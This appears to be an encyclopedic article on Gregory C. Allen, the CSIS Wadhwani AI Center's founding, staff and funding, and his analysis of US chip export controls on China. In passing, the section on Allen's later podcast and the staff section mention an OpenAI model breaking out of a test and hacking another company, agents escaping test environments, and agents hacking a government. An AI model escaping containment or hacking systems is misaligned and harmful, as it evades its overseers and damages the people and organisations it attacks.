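# Gregory C. Allen and the CSIS Wadhwani AI Center

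## Who Allen is, and how the center was founded, staffed and paid for

Gregory C. Allen is an American analyst of technology and national security who founded the Wadhwani AI Center and was its first director. The center is a research program on artificial intelligence policy at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Its researchers write about how governments regulate AI and how armed forces use it, but it is known mostly for Allen's reports on the US effort to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them out of China.

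Admiral Arleigh Burke and David Abshire founded CSIS at Georgetown University in 1962, and it became an independent nonprofit in 1987. CSIS now has more than 275 full-time staff, who work on defense, foreign policy, economic security and technology, and global development. John Hamre ran it from 2000 until 2026, when General Joseph Dunford took over as chief executive.

CSIS takes no positions on policy, so its reports present the conclusions of the people who wrote them, usually two or three. CSIS writers disagree on some subjects, including chips. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a CSIS report (Wessner, 2026), argued that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure a lasting American lead. Allen, who spent four years writing about the same controls at CSIS, views them more favorably. In the abstract of a talk for a 2026 trade show, SEMICON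 Taiwan's *Silicon Security in the New Era of AI*, he argues that the system of controls has lasted better than its critics predicted, though its future depends on smuggling, the allies and the consistency of the Trump administration.

### From the Pentagon to CSIS

Allen worked on AI and defense well before he was known for chips. Harvard's Belfer Center published an early study of his, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, which was done for the research agency of the US intelligence services, according to *Gregory C. Allen* from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. Allen was an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS and wrote a report there on China's AI strategy. He had also been head of market analysis and competitive strategy at the rocket company Blue Origin.

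In September 2019 Allen joined the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the Defense Department's office for getting AI into use across the armed forces, as chief of strategy and communications. Stevens (2019) announced the appointment in *Gregory C. Allen to Serve as Chief of Strategy and Communications*. Allen later became director of strategy and policy. In that post he oversaw the department's AI strategy, worked on personnel policy and on rules for the ethical use of AI, and led talks with foreign governments and militaries, including China's. He therefore had some direct experience of both the American military's plans for AI and talks with Chinese officials before the later argument over Chinese access to chips.

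CSIS hired Allen in April 2022 to direct a new AI Governance Project and made him a senior fellow in its Strategic Technologies Program (CSIS 2022). The announcement listed semiconductors among Allen's fields, but Allen described the project's purpose as a global conversation on "accelerating the responsible and beneficial adoption of AI". Allen's report on chip export controls came out in October 2022, before the Wadhwani AI Center existed, which matters for working out who paid for which work.

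### The founding of the center

CSIS launched the center on April 3, 2023, with a $5 million commitment from Romesh Wadhwani, a Silicon Valley software entrepreneur who sits on the CSIS board of trustees (CSIS 2023). It was originally called the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies, and the launch announcement listed biotechnology, advanced computing and semiconductors alongside AI as technologies of concern. Allen was to recruit the staff, and CSIS promised a board of advisors.

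The AI Governance Project was Allen's previous post, but CSIS did not present the new center as a continuation of it. There is also no reason to treat CSIS's *Renewing American Innovation* project as a predecessor. It also publishes on semiconductors, but it was still issuing its own reports in spring 2026, and CSIS lists it and the Wadhwani AI Center as separate programs within the same department.

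The center quickly found an audience in Congress. On June 21, 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, launched a plan for AI legislation, "SAFE Innovation in the AI Age", at CSIS. Allen later took part in the initiative's forum on national security, and opened the *Written Statement of Gregory C. Allen* by recalling that CSIS had been honored to host Schumer's announcement. That December, The Wire China's *Gregory Allen on the U.S.-China Tech Rivalry* (2023) introduced Allen as one of the most influential analysts in Washington on chip controls.

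### A new director

CSIS advertised for a new director in the summer of 2025. According to the advertisement, the director would set the research agenda, manage the staff, and "secure funding for and manage" the center's budget.

CSIS (2025) announced on November 4 that Aalok Mehta would take the job. Mehta came from Google, where he led policy on responsible AI. He had earlier overseen domestic policy at OpenAI when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 and then ChatGPT. Before and between those jobs, he advised SeedAI, a policy nonprofit, and worked at the White House, the Federal Communications Commission and the House of Representatives. His doctoral research was on AI competition between the United States and China.

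The agenda CSIS set out for Mehta differs in emphasis from Allen's. It covers competition across the whole AI industry, from data centers to frontier models (the most capable ones) and applications. It also covers AI's effect on the economy, including help for workers who have to change jobs and wider education in how to use AI, as well as responsible governance of AI amid growing international rivalry. In the announcement, CSIS did not mention chip export controls or military AI, the two subjects that had taken up much of Allen's time.

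Allen stayed for some months as senior adviser and continued to host *The AI Policy Podcast*, the center's regular show. Episodes that spring covered chip smuggling, Russian military AI and the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon. On April 16, 2026, in CSIS's *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*, Allen announced that he was leaving CSIS and introduced Mehta as the new host.

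Allen now runs Decision Tree Research. SEMICON Taiwan's *Mr. Gregory Allen*, a 2026 speaker biography, describes it as an independent research firm on the geopolitics of strategic technologies, with Allen as founder and chief executive. The biography names no clients or funders. Allen also writes a newsletter, *Decision Tree*, and hosts a weekly show, *The AI Power Podcast*. In its trailer, Allen presented the show as the work of the host of "the original AI Policy Podcast". The subjects have hardly changed. In summer 2026 Allen and a co-host, Adam Goodwin, discussed Nvidia's cuts to its list of approved Asian customers, a reported Chinese advance in chipmaking equipment, and the OpenAI model that broke out of a test and hacked another company. The audience may have changed more. The CSIS reports addressed officials, while Allen wrote the abstract of the Taiwan talk for chip executives, equipment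 suppliers and investors who need planning assumptions for 2027.

### The researchers

The center's staff and contributors have changed almost completely, so anyone citing the center may need to check who was there at the time. An older version of CSIS's *Wadhwani AI Center* page lists the team and contributors from Allen's years. John Costello became deputy director in June 2023. Akhil Thadani wrote with Allen on the semiconductor supply chain, and Hiroki Habuka wrote on Japan's and the G7's approaches to AI governance. Laura Caroli and Matt Mande covered the United Nations' talks on AI. Sadie McCullough managed the program and often joined Allen on the podcast. Georgia Adamson, a research associate, worked on AI policy and US-China competition, according to Lawfare's *Georgia Adamson*.

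By late October 2026 none of those names appeared among the recent authors on CSIS's *Wadhwani AI Center* page. Mehta wrote much of the new material, including commentaries on AI agents that escape their test environments and on the industry's talk of slowing frontier development. Nicole Errera appeared with Mehta on the podcast. Christopher Collins was co-author with Mehta of a September 2026 report on the state of global AI governance. Kateryna Bondar, a fellow who came to CSIS after advising the government of Ukraine on defense and other reforms, as CSIS's *Kateryna Bondar* explains, studies the drone war there; Lilly Min-Chen Lee wrote with Bondar on what China is learning from it. (A byline is not proof of a staff job, and some of these people may be outside contributors.)

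CSIS still lists semiconductor export controls among the center's subjects, but no recent title on the page was about them. Bondar is the clear successor on military research, but no one has clearly taken over the chip research so far.

### The money

The center's money comes from its founding gift, the sponsors of particular reports, and the donors to CSIS as a whole.

Wadhwani's $5 million is the easiest funding to trace. CSIS's *Foundation and Nonprofit* list puts the Wadhwani Foundation in its top band, $250,000 and up. Cause IQ, a company that compiles data on nonprofits, shows a $1,379,167 grant to CSIS from the Wadhwani Charitable Foundation for "general public support". This grant, a little over a quarter of the promised sum, could be an installment, but its stated purpose does not tie it to the center. Even the full $5 million would not keep a research center going indefinitely when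 the director's post alone pays $250,000 to $295,000 a year, which is presumably why CSIS wanted a director who could raise more.

CSIS says in its *Financial Information* that it discloses support for specific projects on the publication's page. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, sponsored the October 2022 report. RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, sponsored the 2024 study of chipmaking equipment. These notices are more useful for judging a particular report than any general list of donors.

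CSIS's *Our Donors* covers gifts of $5,000 or more in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, and includes both money for specific projects and money that CSIS may spend as it likes. The table below lists donors with an obvious interest in chips, AI or defense from CSIS's *Corporations* list, and the national governments from its *U.S. and Allied/Partner Government* list. The last two lists are undated, so the donation bands are a guide to scale and may be out of date.

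| Contribution | Companies and trade groups (selected) | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 and up | Amazon, Qualcomm, General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX | United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan |
| $100,000–$249,999 | ASML, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, Samsung, SK Americas | Australia, Norway, Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
| $50,000–$99,999 | Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Infineon, Semiconductor Industry Association | United Kingdom |
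| $5,000–$49,999 | Apple, Hitachi, Toshiba | Canada, France, Germany, Lithuania, Netherlands, New Zealand, Philippines, Vietnam |

CSIS began disclosing even this much fairly recently. When a reporter asked in 2014 who funded it, a senior vice president said CSIS did not provide such information "as a matter of policy", according to *Heavy Hitters, Deep Pockets*.

Nearly everyone with a stake in chip controls gives CSIS money, but their interests differ, so it is hard to say which conclusions the donations would favor if they influenced its work. Nvidia sells the chips that the controls restrict. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon, and the controls cost it Chinese customers. The US government wrote the rules, and Japan and the Netherlands adopted versions of their own. The donations are also small relative to CSIS's budget. A gift in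 Nvidia's donation band would have been less than 0.25% of CSIS's operating revenue of $42.8 million in fiscal 2019.

That argument is limited because the lists cover all of CSIS and don't show how much of a company's gift, if any, reached the center. Funders, if they exert any pressure, are more likely to influence the choice of subject than the wording of a finding, and a list of names wouldn't reveal either. Wadhwani is also more than an ordinary donor, since he made his career in software and AI companies and sits on the board that governs CSIS. However, his founding gift cannot have been the reason for the October 2022 report, which came out six months before it.

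CSIS promises in its *Ethics & Accountability* statement that it does not lobby, that its scholars are independent and that it has strict policies on conflicts of interest, though the statement does not spell out those policies. Such policies are meant for cases like Mehta's move from Google and OpenAI to a center that writes about both companies. The center has continued to cover OpenAI, including in an October 2026 podcast episode titled "OpenAI Agents Hack Australian Government and Trump Rejects Global Governance at UNGA". Readers can judge how critical that coverage is only from the work itself.

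### The basic terms of export control

An export control is a rule that forbids selling certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government license. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules for chips and most other commercial technology. BIS also keeps the Entity List, a list of foreign organizations to which exports need a license that BIS usually refuses. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. If a factory in Taiwan uses American machines to make a chip, the US government can require a license before the factory ships it to China. The controls are still growing. In November 2026, *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026) reported new restrictions that aim to stop China from getting American technology through data centers in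 other countries.

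## The October 2022 report on chip export controls

On October 7, 2022, BIS issued rules that cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and the means of making them. Allen explained the long, difficult rules in *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, a CSIS report whose introduction RealClearWorld (2022) had published by October 20. In Allen's reading, the government had imposed four restrictions that make sense only together, and it meant to strangle large parts of China's technology industry "with an intent to kill".

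### The critics' puzzle

Part of the policy became public around the start of September, when Nvidia and AMD, two American companies that design AI chips, disclosed that the Commerce Department had restricted sales of their best products to China. For about five weeks, outsiders knew only about this restriction, and many thought it was a mistake.

Their argument, as Allen set it out, was that China's own chip designers could not win customers because Nvidia's chips were better, and with so few customers they could not fund the work needed to catch up. By this reasoning, a ban on Nvidia would hurt Chinese data centers for a while, but it would shift spending to Nvidia's Chinese rivals, giving them the means to catch up and making China stronger in the long run.

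Allen cited an estimate by Fubon Securities Investment Services that Nvidia had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China. That share is partly due to CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which solves many hard programming problems for anyone who uses its chips. A company that switches away from Nvidia alone has to solve those problems again itself. But if every Chinese company has to switch at the same time, they have good reason to build a shared replacement, which could later compete with Nvidia in other countries too.

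Allen accepted this reasoning but replied that it showed only that the September measure could not be the whole policy. He argued that the October 7 controls supplied the rest, because extra customers are of little use to a Chinese chip designer that cannot get a competitive chip made.

### The four restrictions

The first restriction, on the chips themselves, requires a license to send any chip above a certain performance to China. This applies even to an American company that runs a data center there. BIS reviews most applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it refuses them unless there is a strong reason to approve. Allen called this a license requirement in law and a ban in practice. It is still looser than an outright prohibition, because officials can grant licenses without changing the rule.

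A ban on American sellers alone would have left the market to foreign ones, so BIS also used the foreign direct product rule. Under the version for advanced chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022), a chip made abroad needs an American license if it exceeds the performance limit, the seller knows it is going to China, and either the chip or the factory's main equipment was produced with American technology or software. Allen wrote that every advanced chip factory in the world depends on American technology. If so, practically every chip above the limit meets the last condition.

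China could respond by designing its own chips. In a later CSIS commentary, *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, Allen estimated that the Chinese designers Biren and Cambricon had been perhaps a year behind Nvidia in design quality. The second restriction targets such companies. Engineers lay out the billions of transistors on a modern chip with electronic design automation software, and the three leading suppliers (Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor Graphics, owned by Siemens) are all headquartered in the United States. Some Chinese designers were already on the Entity List and could not legally buy this software, but they could use pirated copies or copies from before the ban. BIS now also restricts the manufacture of their chips. A manufacturer in Taiwan or South Korea that makes an advanced AI chip for a Chinese customer without a license risks losing its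 own supply of American machines. Chinese designers therefore have to use Chinese factories, which are well behind.

Allen discussed this restriction under design software, although it mainly affects manufacturing. He wrote that organizations on the Entity List could no longer have any chips made abroad, but BIS applied that stricter treatment to only 28 of them. He described the 28 as chip design and supercomputing firms that the government wanted to put out of business. The 28 also include universities and companies such as SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, which are better known for face and speech recognition than for chips.

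The next way out would be to do everything in China: design the chip there with old software and make it there with older technology. Huawei had announced plans in this direction. The third restriction therefore covers chipmaking equipment. BIS requires a license, again with a presumption of denial, for any goods under US export rules that are going to a Chinese factory that makes

- logic chips (processors) at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, or with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind in modern processors;
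- DRAM, a computer's short-term memory, at 18 nanometers or below; or
- NAND, its long-term memory, with 128 layers or more.

Americans also need a license to ship or service foreign equipment for these factories. Allen thought the service ban was especially hard to evade because chipmaking machines need spare parts and constant attention from the supplier's engineers.

The United States had traditionally tried to keep China two generations behind in chip technology. Allen noted that the new rules went further and were meant to push China back from where it already was. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, already had a 14-nanometer production line, and Allen thought the U.S. government wanted to shut it down, along with the best factories of the memory maker YMTC. He also warned that China had expected something like these controls and had been buying far more equipment than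 it needed, and that nobody could yet judge the consequences.

The fourth restriction blocks the American components China would need to build its own chipmaking machines. Allen considered this the most durable American advantage, since China would have to repeat seven decades of work by the US industry. He described the rule as covering items on the Commerce Control List, the BIS list of sensitive goods, but it is broader and covers anything subject to US export regulations if the seller knows it will be used to make chipmaking equipment in China.

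Allen wrote that officials had foreseen the critics' objection and planned for it, but he named no official who had told him so. The rule offers some support for his claim, because BIS wrote in it that China's ability to make such chips itself would be contrary to American interests. That statement is hard to reconcile with a policy concerned only with Nvidia's sales.

### The threshold, the A100 and the A800

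According to Allen, the controls applied to chips that could both perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, a measure of their interconnect. The interconnect condition was meant to exempt ordinary products such as video game consoles, whose chips mostly work alone. Data centers train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data.

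Allen's interconnect figure matches the rule, but his figure of 300 trillion operations per second simplifies it. BIS multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it works with, and the limit is 4,800. That works out to 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, a common choice for training AI models, and 600 trillion at 8 bits. A chip that could do at most 400 trillion operations per second at 8 bits would exceed Allen's limit, but it would score only 3,200 under the rule, unless it scored higher at another bit length.

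Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, so it needed a license. NVIDIA (2021) advertised 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits. Either figure gives a score of 4,992, which is 4 percent above the limit. (Nvidia also advertised figures twice as high for a shortcut that skips some of the calculations, but BIS does not count those.) The chip's interconnect ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, just enough to meet the other condition.

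A month after the rules came out, Nvidia confirmed that it was selling a substitute in China. In *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, Lee (2022) reported for Reuters that the new A800 moved data between chips at 400 gigabytes per second. The near-ban applied only to chips that met both conditions, so this slower transfer speed exempted the A800, whatever its processing speed. BIS had also covered chips that a customer could reprogram to go faster, but Nvidia said that the A800 could not be reprogrammed this way. An analyst told Lee that it looked like a repackaged A100, though the slower links were a real disadvantage in a data center with thousands of chips. Nvidia had warned that the limits could affect about $400 million of sales in a single quarter, so it had good reason to accept the disadvantage.

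Nvidia modified its newer H100 the same way, and in October 2023 the Biden administration restricted both modified chips, as Fortune (2023) reported. The Federal Register (2023) published the update on October 25, along with a companion rule on chipmaking equipment. BIS kept the 4,800 threshold but dropped the interconnect condition, so a chip with the A100's score needed a license regardless of its interconnect speed.

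BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is roughly the score divided by the area of the chip. According to Export Compliance Daily, a new lower tier covers chips that score between 2,400 and 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and chips that score 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2. A designer can therefore no longer avoid the controls by making a smaller chip of the same quality. BIS explained that some chips below the old limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

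In this part of his report, Allen expected the administration to hold the limits constant so that China would fall further behind as the rest of the world improved, but BIS rewrote them after a year. He also didn't foresee that a company could redesign a chip to pass just under the limit.

### Why not ban only military sales?

Before 2022 the United States mostly tried to keep high-end chips from China's military while selling them to everyone else in China. Allen argued that China's policy of military-civil fusion had made this impossible. The policy is to make the country's best commercial technology available to the armed forces, so a sale to a Chinese company may also be a sale to the military.

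His main example is Intel. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university that builds supercomputers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2022 rule, the US government believed that two of the university's machines were helping with nuclear weapons work. Intel's direct sales ended, but Allen wrote that shell companies kept buying the chips and that the university went on to build new world-class supercomputers with the same banned line. In another CSIS piece, *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, he added that the Chinese military had for years openly requested American chips in its procurement records.

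BIS gave a similar reason for its new limits on what Americans may do for Chinese chip factories. It wrote that military-civil fusion makes it harder to tell which goods are for forbidden uses, which weakens any control that depends on the seller knowing how the goods will be used.

I think the Intel case supports a narrower conclusion than the one Allen drew from it.

A ban on one buyer fails when other companies in the same country can buy freely and pass the goods on. A ban on the whole country helps by removing those legal middlemen, but buyers can set up shell companies outside China instead. The wider ban also harms Chinese companies that have no military business and the American companies that used to supply them. Allen attributed Washington's willingness to accept that harm to years of Chinese provocations, including corporate espionage, forced technology transfer and the abuses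 in Xinjiang. These may explain why the government lost patience, but most of them don't affect whether BIS could have enforced a narrower ban.

### The six gaps

Allen approved of the policy overall, calling it "astutely targeted", and then named six gaps that the administration should deal with quickly.

1. **Chinese-owned companies abroad.** The chip ban depended on where the buyer was, and not on who owned it. Allen imagined Chinese cloud companies buying 10 percent more chips than they needed for dozens of foreign data centers, then smuggling the surplus home.
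2. **A slow Entity List.** Cambricon was still not on it, although its customers included blacklisted suppliers of supercomputers to the Chinese military. A shell company can change its name in days. Allen did welcome a separate rule change that let the Commerce Department block exports to any Chinese organization within 60 days.
3. **Older chips.** China could look for leverage in the less advanced chips that go into washing machines, cars and aircraft. Its share of the world's chipmaking capacity had already grown from 9 percent in 2011 to 16 percent in 2021, mostly in older technology.
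4. **American research that might help China.** DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was funding open-source technology that might compete with the products of American chip companies, and export controls do not reach open-source work. Allen admitted that the public descriptions were too thin to be sure.
5. **Allies.** The United States had consulted them but acted alone. Taiwan had signaled that its companies would comply, and Allen wanted Europe, Japan and South Korea to cooperate as well.
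6. **BIS's resources.** The bureau's budget had grown, but mostly for unrelated new duties such as regulating exports of small firearms. Allen wanted more money and staff for it, and more help from the intelligence agencies.

Allied cooperation matters more than its place on the list suggests, because the third restriction, on which the first two depend, needed the support of the Dutch and Japanese governments. The new foreign direct product rules covered chips and supercomputers. They covered Dutch or Japanese machines sold to Chinese chip factories only if the buyer was one of the 28 marked organizations, which did not include SMIC or YMTC. BIS could stop Americans from helping with other sales of these machines, but it had no general way to stop the sales themselves.

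The staff shortage at BIS affects the rest of export control enforcement, because dealing with smuggling, shell companies and the Entity List requires people who can investigate. BIS expected the new rules to bring in 1,700 more license applications a year.

### The report's influence

Others quickly adopted Allen's four-part reading, beginning with his own colleagues. Another CSIS paper, on what the controls meant for American firms and allies, credited Allen and presented his four restrictions as the rules' "four broad objectives". The four linked steps are Allen's interpretation, though a well-supported one. BIS itself divided the rules into two areas, advanced computing and chipmaking.

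That November, Allen made the argument for general readers in a TIME essay, Allen (2022). EU Cyber Direct, a European research network, lists the report among its resources. In October 2023, a TIME article on Readly, *Tighter export controls on computer chips escalate the U.S. rivalry with China* (2023), cited a report by Allen in discussing how far the controls reach. The article contrasted national security adviser Jake Sullivan's description of the controls as a "small yard and high fence" with the view that they spill over into ordinary business and trade.

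In April 2023, Allen testified on export controls before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress (Allen 2023). In December 2025, he appeared before a Senate subcommittee to discuss China's challenge to American AI leadership (Allen 2025).

A stronger claim appears in Allen's speaker biography for SEMICON Taiwan, which quotes The Economist as placing his work at the center of current US policymaking. The biography gives no title or date for the article. Without the original context, the remark is weak evidence, and it is unclear whether The Economist meant the 2022 report, a later one or Allen himself.

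The report came out after the October 7 controls, so it cannot have shaped them, and people who were in the government at the time point to other origins. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, told The Wire China in 2026 that the controls continued what the first Trump administration had done to Huawei. In *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, a magazine feature, several former officials credited the skill and determination of their colleague Tarun Chhabra. Allen could have influenced only the later rules, and the evidence that he did is mixed at best. Congress and its advisers listened to him while officials were revising the controls, but the A800 loophole that BIS closed in October 2023 was not among his six gaps.

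## Whether the controls work: the 2024 equipment study and the dispute since

The October 7 controls work only if China cannot make advanced chips itself, and making them requires chipmaking equipment. In late 2024, Allen published a CSIS study of the equipment industry, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, to answer people who thought the controls were backfiring. He showed that their account does not fit the sales and spending figures well. He had much less evidence on how far the controls had set China back, which is still disputed.

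### The 2024 equipment study

The critics argue that banning equipment sales finances Chinese rivals, as they had argued about Nvidia's chips. They add that American suppliers lose revenue they would have spent on research. If these were the main effects, Chinese equipment makers should have grown rapidly after the controls, and American sales to China should have dropped.

Allen checked this against company accounts, US trade statistics and Chinese policy documents. The documents show that Beijing wanted to replace foreign equipment well before April 2018, when the United States began the current series of chip controls by cutting off the telecommunications company ZTE. A 2006 plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology. A 2015 roadmap set targets, including a 30 percent Chinese share of equipment for 20–14 nanometer production before 2025 and Chinese-made extreme ultraviolet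 (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, by 2030.

Chinese toolmakers progressed slowly. In 2023 they supplied 9.6 percent of the chipmaking equipment bought in China, by value, and 3.2 percent of the equipment bought worldwide. The research firm Bernstein put their share of the Chinese market at 15 percent, and Allen did not try to resolve the difference. Almost all of the equipment they supplied was for older kinds of chips.

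Allen also collected the research spending of the eight largest listed Chinese equipment makers. It had grown very fast since 2015, and the growth slowed somewhat after 2021, so no boom began with the controls. Growth may have slowed because the 2022 rules cut these firms off from American parts and expertise. Allen also gave an explanation less favorable to the controls, which was that Chinese factories may have rushed to buy foreign machines before the next ban, reducing demand for Chinese ones. He wrote that the data could not show which explanation was correct.

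The same rush makes his figures on foreign suppliers harder to interpret. The three largest American equipment makers (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) increased their revenue faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate). ASML and the two leading Japanese firms also did better in China. But in July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and another supplier, ASM, told investors that Chinese customers would probably buy less soon because they were still absorbing the machines they already had. If Chinese factories simply bought early, the suppliers' losses would come after the period Allen studied, and his figures would be weaker evidence against the claim that controls deprive American firms of revenue.

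The data also leaves out Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, whose new equipment subsidiaries publish no accounts. The figures exclude Huawei's research spending and any machines it builds for its own secret network of chip factories. Shanghai Microelectronics Equipment is missing too. Allen thought the overall trend was still about right. But both companies work on lithography, so the data is least complete at the chokepoint where a Chinese breakthrough would matter most.

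### How sales moved offshore

Allen divided the American firms' equipment sales to China, wherever the equipment shipped from, by all exports of such equipment to China from the United States. The ratio rose from 1.1 in 2016 to 1.6 in 2021 and 3.1 in 2024.

In 2021, then, the firms sold $160 worth of equipment to China for every $100 worth that left the United States. About $60 of the $160, or 38 percent, came from factories in other countries. By 2024 they sold $310 worth for every $100, so about $210, or 68 percent, came from elsewhere. (This is approximate, because the trade statistics also include anything that other companies exported.)

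The ratio nearly doubled, but that does not show that American exports fell. If sales to China also nearly doubled in those years, exports from the United States would have stayed about level, and the new business would have gone to factories in places like Singapore and Malaysia.

Industry sources told Allen that firms originally did this to legally avoid rules that covered only goods shipped from the United States. KLA's chief executive had made a similar point to investors in 2020, saying that a new rule would affect the tools KLA made in California but that the company also had factories in Israel and Singapore. Allen concluded that half measures bring nearly all the costs of a strict policy and few of its benefits. The ratio supports his point about costs, but it doesn't establish that a strict policy would be worth having, and an opponent of the controls could cite it to argue for dropping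 them.

### Would China ever stop?

Allen's broadest claim is that no change in American or allied policy would persuade China to stop trying to replace American equipment. He asked readers to imagine the United States offering to sell China unlimited nuclear submarines. China, he argued, would buy them, copy them as fast as possible and keep funding its own submarine industry, and the extra revenue for American shipbuilders would not make up for this. Allen admitted that the example was extreme, but he used it again before a Senate subcommittee on December 2, 2025, extending it from chipmaking equipment to AI chips.

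The comparison is a good answer to the claim that revenue alone justifies a sale, but a worse guide to how the chip industry behaves. A submarine has one buyer, the navy, which does what the government wants. Most chipmaking machines go to companies that need to produce working chips, and after years of subsidies and official targets, those companies still bought at least 85 percent of their equipment from foreign suppliers. Their preference for foreign machines slows self-reliance, and a ban prevents them from acting on it.

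Allen's example of the memory maker YMTC supports the same conclusion. In 2019 YMTC and its suppliers put more than 800 people to work full-time on removing American technology, although no significant US controls applied to the company yet. Allen used this to show that Chinese firms act on fear of future controls. But they feared American controls, and would have had less to fear without the ban on ZTE. He conceded that the controls had increased China's desire for its own equipment, but replied that wanting the equipment doesn't make China able to build it. That is true, but it changes the question from whether China would stop developing its own equipment to how fast it can do so.

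The US government has since tried something close to the experiment. Six days after Allen testified, President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip, though not the company's best. The same day, the Justice Department announced arrests for smuggling the same chips (The Washington Times, 2025). The rules that followed in January require an outside review of the chips, forbid military use and cap China's purchases at half of what American customers buy, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*.

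The Associated Press reported in *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) that the Commerce Department has approved about 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, including a comparable model from AMD. Few seem to have arrived. Grunewald estimated in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November. One likely reason, described in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), is that Beijing is trying to do without American chips in order to build up its own.

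So China was reluctant to take the offer, whereas in the submarine story it leaps at it. That reluctance supports Allen's conclusion better than the story did. The main objection is that the offer came too late. After seven years of controls, and with chip sales now part of trade negotiations, no Chinese company could count on the supply lasting. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* points out that American officials did not previously treat export controls as bargaining chips.

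### The critics' best arguments

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the bans close a $50 billion market to American companies, protect Chinese chipmakers from competition and force them to improve. He says sales would keep China dependent on American technology. Chan (2026) reported in *The Nvidia scandal is heightening America's AI rivalry with China* that Nvidia's sales in China have plummeted. At least some of the lost revenue now goes to Chinese rivals.

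In his testimony Allen replied that Nvidia could not have counted on keeping its lead in China even without controls. Chinese chipmakers have state support and benefit from industrial espionage, and their home market is large enough for them to reach an efficient scale without exporting. He also pointed to solar cells and electric cars, where the United States imposed no controls and China came to lead. Tesla now buys more than 95 percent of the parts for its Shanghai factory locally, and the suppliers it helped to develop also sell to its competitors. Allen warned against reading too much into such cases, and he was right to, since he had picked two industries in which China succeeded. They show that open trade does not reliably keep China dependent, but not that controls would have done so.

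Other CSIS writers make arguments that are harder for Allen to answer. The United States had already tried to restrict China's access to advanced processors in the early 2000s, and CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* concludes that this made China try harder to build its own chip industry. That weakens Allen's point about timing, because the earliest plan he cites dates from 2006, before the current controls but after the earlier attempt.

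Wessner, who thinks that controls only buy time, wants the government to combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment at home. Allen would not necessarily disagree about the investment, and his stated aim is only to make China's goals as expensive and complicated to reach as possible. They differ mostly on how much a delay is worth, which depends on how long the contest lasts. Some people, including Anthropic, expect AI systems to start building their own successors soon. According to Rhodium Group, they think the country ahead at that point may keep its lead. If so, a delay of a few years could be worth almost anything. If AI develops gradually over decades, a delay is worth much less and Wessner has the better argument.

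### SMIC, Huawei and DeepSeek

Allen thought in 2022 that Washington wanted to shut down SMIC's 14-nanometer line, but SMIC advanced to 7 nanometers. He testified in December 2025 that export controls had kept the company stuck there for years.

He is probably right, but most of the credit belongs to a decision made three years before the October 7 controls. In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to cancel the export license for an EUV machine that SMIC had reportedly ordered in April 2018.

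Huawei released a 7-nanometer AI chip, made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in 2019, a year before Nvidia sold one. In 2020 the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC, at least for a time, just as Beijing was ordering government agencies to get rid of foreign technology, and Huawei could not meet the demand. This is perhaps the best evidence that a control can do lasting damage to a strong Chinese competitor, though it concerns chip manufacturing rather than Nvidia's sales.

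Early in 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released a leading model that, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, it had trained on Nvidia chips. Many people took this as proof that the controls had failed. Allen responded by citing DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip bans, not money. Liang also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. Allen attributed the difference to the H800, the modified H100 that Nvidia sold in China.

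If so, DeepSeek's experience shows that loose controls hinder developers, but that good engineers can succeed despite them. It is weak evidence about tight controls, because the first version of the rules allowed the H800.

### Allied controls

Allen had asked in 2022 for more help from allies, and this forecast has held up fairly well. The Biden administration got Japan and the Netherlands to overhaul their own controls on chipmaking equipment, though the new rules did not entirely match the American ones. One obstacle is that the American controls rest on the Entity List, the foreign direct product rule and limits on what US citizens may do, which another government can copy only if its own law gives it similar powers. Allen published a CSIS report on the allies' current powers in 2025. In his testimony, he listed that report, the equipment study and a report on DeepSeek and Huawei among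 five of his papers that described flaws in how Washington carried out the policy.

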